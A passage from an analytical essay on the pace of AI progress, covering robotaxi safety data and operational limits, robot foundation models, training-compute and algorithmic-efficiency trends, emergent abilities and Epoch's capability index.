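By late 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars and operated in 15 American cities. Tesla had registered more than 1,500 driverless vehicles in Texas by November, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Neither company has shown that software drives more cheaply than people do. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

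### What deep learning replaced

These cars share much of their design with the entries in the desert race. Waymo's cars measure distances with lasers, combine several sensors to estimate their own position, and rely on a map that people prepared beforehand. DARPA gave its teams a file of coordinates, while Waymo makes its own, far more detailed maps. The first step in Waymo's plan for Germany was to map the city's streets with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

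Deep learning mainly changed how the car interprets what its sensors detect. Stanley's software only had to decide whether a square of ground was safe to drive on, not whether an obstacle was a rock or a fence post. In a city, the car has to distinguish a post from a child, because the child may run into the road. Deep networks learn to do this from large numbers of labelled recordings. Other networks learn from recorded traffic to predict where each pedestrian, cyclist and car will probably go next.

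The way cars choose a path has also changed, though less completely. Stanley compared possible paths by adding up penalties that engineers had defined. Developers now train networks on human driving to do part of this work, but keep some explicit rules. Waymo's cars, for example, have instructions to stop and take their turn at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power.

Sensors, maps, computing power and test mileage have all improved since 2007, along with the software. Nobody has run 2007 software in a modern car, as Fichte and colleagues did with old solvers on modern computers, so there is no good estimate of how much of the gain came from deep learning. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians or ordinary drivers, though, and deep networks were much better than earlier methods at the kind of problem that recognising them involves. Deep networks therefore probably made driverless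 service in a busy city possible years earlier than older methods would have, although it still took eight years to get from AlexNet to the first public rides.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed evidence on safety is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's researchers used police reports and official mileage figures to estimate how often human drivers crash. They sorted crashes into 11 types and compared the rates, regardless of who was at fault. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

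Two other comparisons use fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one by Kusano and colleagues, who also compared Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the other, which counts insurance claims. The last row of the table comes from figures that Waymo published in September 2026, which have not been peer reviewed.

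| Miles without a driver | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes; 55% fewer crashes in police reports |
| 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
| 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries |
| 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

The last row implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That is one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000.

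The figures for human drivers are uncertain. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that Waymo has to report its crashes but people often don't report theirs, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Crashes that set off an airbag are harder to overlook. Waymo's cars had 13 of these over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, and the company estimated that human drivers would have had 78 over the same distance.

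Insurance claims are less prone to underreporting, because people who want compensation have a reason to report a crash. They also help test whether Waymo's advantage comes from using new cars. When Waymo was compared with only the latest human-driven models, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions in claims were 86% and 90%, only slightly smaller than in the comparison with all drivers.

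Neither check removes every doubt. Waymo supplied much of the data and wrote the main study. The human benchmarks cover only surface streets and exclude freeways. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, a limitation analysts have raised (Quartz, 2026). Fatal crashes are too rare for a precise comparison. American drivers have slightly more than one per 100 million miles, so at that rate even 270 million miles would produce only a few.

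Still, plausible errors in the baseline can't explain such a large difference in injury crashes. Even if researchers had overestimated human injury crashes by a factor of two, Waymo's cars would have had about 64% fewer. The software very probably drives more safely than the average person on the streets where it operates.

### Where the service still needs people

Waymo's cars work within fixed areas, which the company extends piece by piece, whereas a human driver can usually cope with a new town or a storm. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company made this expansion across five markets in October 2026.

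Weather limits where driverless cars operate. Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the warm southern states, and in November 2026 Waymo's northernmost service area was Denver. Rain causes problems in the south too. In May 2026 floodwater washed one of Waymo's cars off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its vehicles to correct their software. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo said it had fixed the problem by October.

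The cars also get help from people passengers never see. Brooks distinguishes agents who answer passengers' calls, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut a door left open. He argues that this service is not what companies promised when they said cars would drive themselves.

California publishes figures on the remote staff. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per 100 rides. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, which works out to one stop every 206 miles. That distance is not much longer than the 2005 desert course, though city streets are far harder. The events are also not comparable, because Stanley's engineers counted failures that forced a driver to intervene,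 while a Waymo car that needs advice can usually stop and wait for it.

Stopping causes problems when many driverless cars do it at once. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which retells an investigation by Fast Company magazine, reports that many of Waymo's cars froze at dead traffic lights instead of taking turns, and that there were too few remote staff to help them all. The cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Workers had to move about 60 of them by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

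Construction sites have caused the most serious trouble with regulators. Waymo began freeway service in 2025, paused it in May 2026 because its cars were entering closed roadworks, and resumed it at the end of July. On November 11 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered another construction zone and one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the latest incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. The company then suspended freeway trips in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

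These problems are consistent with the crash figures, because a car that very rarely hits people can still block a fire engine, which crash statistics don't include. The problems do show that driverless cars became safe on ordinary days before they could handle rare situations, which human drivers often manage with common sense or a few words to a police officer.

### One network for many movements

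Engineers used to program or train a robot arm separately for each job. With robot foundation models, developers are trying to do for movement what language models did for text. They train one large network on many tasks, often with several kinds of robot, and then give it instructions in ordinary words.

Many such models start from a network that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can match the words "blue cup" to part of an image before it ever controls an arm. The developers then train it to compute movements:

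(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = f(images, instruction, joint positions)

Here f is the network and a₁ to aₖ are its next k commands. Each command sets a target for every joint and for the gripper. The images show the scene at that moment. The robot carries out some of the commands, takes new pictures, and runs the network again. If the cup has moved, the next set of commands can correct for it.

Most of the training examples come from people who operate robots by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. The training procedure adjusts the network until its commands resemble the operator's. Pomerleau trained a car on human driving in much the same way decades earlier. The newer systems use larger networks, perform a wider range of tasks and draw on knowledge from pictures and text.

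Reported success rates for these robots are imprecise because researchers often make only ten or twenty attempts per task, since someone has to reset the scene after each one. If a robot picks up a glass in all of 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a robot that fails that often has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. No household robot has a reliability record comparable to Waymo's, which covers hundreds of millions of miles.

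### Running and handling

Beijing held half-marathons for humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026. A robot that can cover 21 km on two legs has far better balance and endurance than most of those at DARPA's 2015 finals. It needs joints that don't overheat and a way to recharge or replace its batteries.

But a runner repeats one movement, and only its feet have to touch anything. The 2015 course tested work with doors, valves and tools, and a robot could outrun every human without showing that it can do any of this. A race may also show little about the robot's own decisions if people steer it or choose its path.

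Brooks doubts that useful robot hands will come soon. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. He expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes to see them by 2040. In his 2026 review he wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that can get around an ordinary home with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and he complains that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways.

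He counts a demonstration only if it works repeatedly. By that standard, he finds no robot that can do even one of the jobs of caring for an elderly person, such as helping them into bed or washing them. In a 2019 promotional film, a humanoid carried a parcel from a van to a doorstep, and he thinks robots are not much closer to doing this reliably now than they were then.

There is a technical reason to take his doubts seriously. A person picking up an egg continually adjusts their grip to what they feel, but a video shows only where the fingers went. Text and pictures were abundant before anyone trained large models on them, while nobody had been collecting records of touch and force on a similar scale. If learning to handle objects requires such data, even a very large network may not be able to learn the skill from video.

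Laboratories that train robot foundation models are betting that this gap will close as it did for language. They expect more robots and simulation to provide more data, and they expect a network that has learned many tasks to need fewer examples of the next one. They can cite how quickly language models improved after years of slow gains from separate programs for separate tasks, and LeCun's failed prediction about the object on the table.

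This reply shows that the lack of a convincing demonstration today is weak evidence about 2030, but not that one is near. A language model could learn from text that people had already written, but a robot company has to pay for most of its recordings, and a physical robot can't practise faster than real time. Answering a question about a pushed table is also much easier than moving the objects on it without breaking them.

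Brooks' record as a forecaster doesn't settle the matter either. He mostly predicts that something will not happen before a given year, and anyone can make such predictions safely by choosing late dates. He also had to decide whether a service with remote helpers counts as driverless. He still predicts that no major city will have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many of Waymo's passengers would say they already have one, though a Waymo car recently dropped Brooks off somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support.

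### Why service came so long after the demonstration

Some people conclude from the gap between the 2007 race and public rides that making a machine reliable takes decades after it first works. Others think the cars were ready much earlier and that law and fear of liability kept them off the roads.

Brooks holds a broad version of the first view. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software then usually needs twenty years or more to spread. The free operating system Linux, for example, dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He thinks hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs more than fifty years of wide use to reshape an economy. He saw a talk about Dickmanns's self-driving car in 1987, so he puts the gap at over thirty years.

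Crash records from the 2010s support the first view for cars. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* analysed tests by five manufacturers between September 2014 and March 2017. The test cars had one crash every 42,017 miles, against about one every 500,000 miles for ordinary cars. The comparison is unfair to the test cars, because manufacturers had to report even minor collisions, and most of the crashes were minor. Often another driver had run into the back of the test car. But even with people aboard who could prevent some crashes, the test cars' record gave regulators no good reason to let them drive alone.

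A successful race also reveals little about whether a car is ready for ordinary driving. Stanley drove 132 miles without help in 2005. If human drivers have an injury crash about every 260,000 miles, a car that matches them must go about 2,000 times as far without a dangerous failure, which takes eleven doublings. If the distance doubled every eighteen months, a car that could just manage the desert course in 2005 would match human drivers around 2022. That rate is only an assumption, and most of Stanley's possible failures would not have injured anyone. Still, as with the desert race, steady improvement could have produced a long wait and then a sudden success.

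Texas offers evidence against the legal explanation. Lawmakers allowed driverless cars for passengers and freight in 2017, but Tesla launched its Austin service only in mid-2025, and Waymo's operations in the city were still small at the end of 2024. If permission had been the main obstacle, companies should have started service soon after 2017. Texas Public Radio quotes Kara Kockelman, an engineer who studies driverless cars, as saying that the state's permissive rules were one reason the companies started in Austin. The rules therefore influenced where service began, but there is much less evidence that they determined when it began.

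California's rules have had a clearer effect. Waymo needed the state's approval in August 2026 to expand into Sacramento and San Diego, and it can't use the freeways until it convinces the state that it has fixed its software. But the ban followed software failures, which had also led Waymo to stop freeway service in May before California ordered it to.

Liability is harder to rule out than legislation as a cause of the delay, because a company may hold back a legal product for fear of lawsuits. The insurance study suggests that Waymo now faces far fewer claims per mile than human drivers do. Nobody could have known this in 2017, when the company had almost no driverless miles. Ten million miles are enough to compare injury crashes, but comparing deaths takes hundreds of millions. Part of the delay may therefore have come from proving that the cars were safe rather than making them safe.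 If so, a society willing to accept more risk could have had them sooner.

On balance, reliability explains more of the delay than law does, but later steps can be faster. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and 15 by October 2026, so most of the wait came before the first city. Other technologies may not have to wait as long. Dictation software went on sale in the 1990s even though it made many mistakes, because users could see and correct them.

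## Computing power, algorithms and sudden results

A third account of AI's past is that the inputs to AI grew for decades, and each result appeared when they reached the level it required. Most results could then be recent even though the growth behind them is old. Self-driving cars may have followed a similar pattern, improving steadily for years before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a human driver. Of these inputs, computing power is the easiest to check, because researchers can estimate how much of it AI systems used as far back as the 1950s.

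### Training compute since the 1950s

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems. On its trend line, training compute rose from about 30,000 operations in 1952 to about 200 trillion in 2010, then grew faster.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17–29) |
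| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months (4–9) |
| Late 2015–2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months (8–17) |

The largest systems started with about a hundred times as much training compute as the others, and their slower growth may be noise, since there are only 16 of them. More recently, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

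Training compute doubled about as many times from 2010 to 2025 as in the previous 52 years. Between 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt presented his perceptron, and 2010, it doubled about 29 times, at one doubling every 21.3 months. In the 15 years after 2010, it doubled about 30 times, at one doubling every six months.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual systems suggest that 30 doublings is slightly low for the later period. The largest system on its list from 2010, a language model from Johns Hopkins University, took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, which is 33 doublings. Counting from the smallest system of 2010 gives 40, but this compares a small project with a giant one. The figure for the earlier period is less certain because it depends on only 19 systems. The estimated doubling time of 17 to 29 months gives between 21 and 37 doublings from 1958 to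 2010.

These numbers fit neither simple account. About half of the doublings came before 2010, when almost nothing useful was happening according to the view that progress is mostly recent. But the second half took less than a third as long as the first, so growth was not steady either, even when counted in doublings. Sevilla and colleagues also found no sudden jump in training compute when deep learning arrived, and their results barely changed whether they started the new era in 2010 or 2012. Compute began growing faster around then, while the best programs' results on ImageNet improved abruptly.

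If training compute had kept doubling every 21.3 months from the level of the Johns Hopkins model, it would have reached AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in roughly 2016 and the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in roughly 2050. On the threshold account, the faster growth in compute therefore brought AlexNet forward by only a few years and GPT-3 by about thirty. Better algorithms would have shortened GPT-3's delay by reducing the compute needed, but probably not to as little as ten years.

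### Money, chips and data

Most of the extra growth came from spending. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these roughly match the fivefold annual growth in training compute. At 49% a year, chip performance per dollar doubles about every 20 months, almost exactly the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. This suggests that researchers before 2010 mostly waited for computers to become cheaper, and that later researchers also bought far more computing power. However, the chip figure covers only a few years, and the gains came in spurts.

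The effect of a large budget is clearest around the start of 2016. Google's DeepMind laboratory used about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for the version of its Go program AlphaGo that Epoch dates to January 2016. That was 190 times the 10¹⁹ FLOP that Microsoft had used a month earlier for ResNet, the best image network of its day. Sevilla and colleagues attribute such leaps to the budgets of large companies.

Graphics processors made it easier to buy computing power for training. Manufacturers designed these chips to draw video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. AlexNet depended on them, and companies later connected thousands of them to train a single model.

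They also trained for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. This can't continue for long, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends leading models will reach that limit around 2027. Companies can still buy more chips, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories have increased their AI computing power faster than that because they use a minority of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that their growth will depend more on total chip production once their share is large, and that the industry already invests almost $1 trillion a year.

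Computing power is of little use without enough data. AlexNet needed a collection like ImageNet, and language models needed the text that people had put on the internet since the 1990s. A result may therefore become possible only when the last of several inputs is available.

Sevilla and colleagues cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, as one of the works that link AI's abilities to scale. Sutton argued that researchers kept building their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, eventually overtook those programs. He called the lesson bitter because it leaves researchers so little credit for their insight into their subject. IBM's statistical speech recogniser fits his argument well.

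But extra computing power helps only methods that can use it, and the older type of SAT solver gained nothing from faster hardware alone. This is consistent with Sutton's claim about which methods win, but it means that the growth of computing power can't explain AI's history by itself. An explanation also needs an estimate of what better methods added.

### How researchers measure better algorithms

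The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same score. If a new method needs a quarter as much, its efficiency gain is 4. Researchers then multiply the two kinds of progress:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A 2020 OpenAI study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found a much larger drop for language, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew roughly ten-million-fold in that time. Measured in doublings, algorithms therefore contributed about 60% as much as compute, which is within the range Grace had found for older kinds of software.

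In a later Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho warns readers not to trust such numbers much. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies often don't reveal how much compute they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. The 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could have made the study's estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

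OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Epoch infers gains of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison and other GPT models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with short-lived benchmarks by combining 38 of them into a single capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed

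C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Any capability that compute could not explain counted as better software. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

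This estimate is fragile because it depends on three families of four models each. The first two families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Still, the central figures are useful for comparing the two inputs. With k at 0.168, a fivefold yearly increase in compute adds about 0.27 points a year, almost the same as the 0.3 from better software.

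### A few inventions that work better at scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that an improvement saves the same percentage of compute in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption and found it wrong for the most important invention.

They began with a small transformer and undid one modern improvement at a time, then measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the changes they tested since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with published estimates for better data and a few other changes they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far below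 22,000-fold.

The missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. As training compute C grows, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where α depends on the design. If the new design has a larger α than the old one, the efficiency gain is

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

so it grows with the amount of compute. If the two values are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Modern and early transformers had nearly equal values, while LSTMs had a clearly lower one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. (The first figure matches the combined gain above.)

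Extended to the training budgets of 2023, these curves imply a total gain of about 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The second change dates from 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. The benefit of this change also depends on scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the doublings.

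The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTMs in the experiment used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than 2023 budgets, and the largest had about 20 million adjustable numbers. A small error in α could change the total a great deal, although the two changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the designs by 25% either way. They also note that few people have studied LSTMs at scale, and that better settings for them might narrow the gap.

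If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of inventions came from one invention, whose benefits grew as companies spent more. The apparent rate of progress then depends on the model used for comparison. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. For a laboratory with little computing power, algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips did.

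Better data may account for much of the rest. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a similar idea by combining published designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better collections raised efficiency 12-fold, and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For the 2025 collection, a program selected the most useful pages from a far larger part of the web.

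Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, so they would have missed most gains that appear only at larger scales. They expect careful selection of training text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. They also think the main benefit of better designs was to keep very large training runs from failing, which an efficiency figure doesn't measure.

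The estimates agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that three well-known figures of roughly threefold to fourfold progress a year describe different things, including the cost of running a finished model. Newer models clearly need less compute for the same result, but the language estimates begin in 2012, so they can't show whether algorithms improved faster after that date than before it.

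### How smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five imaginary models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before.

| Relative compute | Success on one step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.3% |
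| 10 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

Success on one step rises by ten percentage points each time, while success on the whole task rises by one point at first and by 40 at the end. If researchers gave the first model a test of 20 such tasks, it would have a 95% chance of scoring zero, and they might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

How abrupt this looks also depends on how fast compute grows. If it grows fivefold a year, the tenfold increase needed to go from 20% to 60% takes about 17 months. At the pace before 2010, it would have taken about six years, and people might have called the change gradual. There is no leap in either case if the success rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies success on the whole task by a slightly smaller factor than the one before.

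A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a fixed level, its result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes that level, even though the score itself rises smoothly.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Language models seemed to provide many real cases of sudden improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On a test of short sums such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about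 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when it was first shown only one example. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Two years later, Google's PaLM did better than chance with eight times the compute and no major change in design. GPT-3's poor result was therefore due, at least in part, to a lack of scale.

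Wei and colleagues knew that their scoring method might create some of the jumps. In six tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answer a steadily higher probability even while their scores stayed near chance. But some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which require only one correct choice, so the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that most of the jumps came from measures that are all-or-nothing or nonlinear, like the ten-step score above. When they scored the same answers with a measure that changes gradually, performance mostly rose smoothly and predictably. Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

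Later researchers found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on MMLU and on a Chinese exam benchmark. Like accuracy, this probability stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models were trained on addition from different random starting points. Even with a gradual measure, their results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned the skill and one of models that had not.

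*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) identifies the training step at which a skill appeared and the few parts of the network responsible for it. When the researchers altered those parts in an earlier copy of the model, the skill appeared sooner. They also describe a theory that reconciles sudden and steady progress. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its average performance will rise smoothly. Progress in mathematical solvers followed the same pattern.

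A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. This seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues convincingly explain the jumps on long sums, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but their explanation works less well for models that differ only in their random starting point.

A jump that comes from the metric may still matter for dating AI progress. A customer who needs all ten steps done correctly gains little from a model that averages eight, so the model becomes useful to them suddenly even if its skill at each step grew smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing scores are a poor guide to how quickly the underlying ability changed, but they do not object to such scores in themselves.

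### Whether the threshold account predicts anything

The threshold account is easy to apply after the fact. Compute has risen for seventy years, so any success will coincide with some amount of it that one can call the threshold. If a machine still fails at something, one can say that it has not reached the threshold yet. GPT-3's failure on Word in Context in 2020 was consistent with either too little compute or a bad design, and its developers could not use the account to tell which was the cause.

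The compute threshold at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues warn that better data or training can lower it, and their own list includes an example. One method of teaching models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion adjustable numbers worse and helped only much larger ones, but other researchers soon achieved the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design. If both the inputs and the thresholds can change, the account can fit almost any history.

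Compute can't be the whole explanation. According to Epoch's article, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely cause. Reasoning models also use far more computing power to answer each question, which training compute does not include. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, but the trend in actual training compute doesn't show this gain.

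Supporters of the account could use it to make real predictions if they named the threshold in advance. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring small models with a gradual measure, fitting a curve to the results, and using it to predict the size at which the ordinary score will jump. Researchers would then train larger models and compare their scores with the prediction. If the gradual measure also jumped, the change would be more than an effect of scoring.

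Wei and colleagues could not make such a prediction in 2022. They could see the models improving before their scores rose, but could not predict when the scores would rise. There may be a limit to how precise any forecast can be, since identical models with different random starting points can learn a skill at different times or not at all. Averages, such as a language model's loss, are easier to predict. Loss has followed a smooth curve over more than seven powers of ten in scale, so a forecaster could have expected language models to keep getting better at predicting text, but could not have used the curve to predict the year in which a model would learn to add.

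## Whether the pace changed after 2023

Someone can accept that AI improved for decades and still think progress has sped up in the last two or three years. This is the narrowest version of the view that most progress is recent, and the easiest to test, because researchers have scored well over a hundred language models since 2022. But they used different tests for different models, so the scores have to be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

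### Linking models that took different tests

Once new models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, researchers move on to a harder one, and they rarely go back to run old models on it. Epoch's index, the ECI, connects old and new models through others that took both tests. It assumes that

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function from METR's time-horizon curve. Epoch adjusts C, D and a together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

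Suppose a is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, and 88% means that it is two units higher. Model A scores 50% on the easy test. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, so it is two units above A. Model C scores 88% on the hard test, so it is two units above B and four above A, although A and C have no test in common. C should therefore score about 98% on the easy test.

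Epoch's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Errors can build up along a chain of comparisons, which makes the distance between models released many years apart less certain. Lewis's objection that the assumed curve determines the distances still applies, so a faster rise on this index may not be faster on a scale that assumes a different curve.

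### From 8 points a year to 15

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had beaten every earlier model, then fitted two straight lines that met at a single date. It tried 5,000 dates, and the lines fitted best when they met on April 8, 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

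Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. Across 2,000 random resamples of the data, two lines scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The resampling also showed that the later pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and that the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

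Epoch AI advises caution with estimates for models from before 2023, because few of them have enough scores. The table shows seven of the models that held the record, with yearly rates calculated from Epoch's data.

| Model | Release | ECI (range) | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 (89–116) | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 (104–122) | 38 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (115–133) | 7 |
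| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 (117–130) | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 (140–144) | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 (152–158) | 14 |

The index rose about 13 points a year between GLaM and GPT-4, then hardly moved for thirteen months. After April 2024 it rose again, at a rate not much faster than before GPT-4. So the same data could show fast growth interrupted by a pause of about a year, rather than a slow period followed by a fast one.

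The early scores are too uncertain to show which of these descriptions is right. If GLaM's true score were 116, the top of its range, the pace from GLaM to GPT-4 would fall to about 8 points a year. Epoch reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. But without them, the period before the break is mostly the slow year after GPT-4, so even a modest pace afterward would look like an acceleration.

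METR's time horizons also show a speedup, though Epoch dates it to October 2024 and estimates it at only 40%. This is some confirmation of the speedup in Epoch's index, because the index did not include METR's tasks when it launched.

### Eight possible curves

Epoch AI's first analysis tested only whether two straight lines fit the data better than one, and did not test for a smooth acceleration. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers eight possible curves and four measures of capability.

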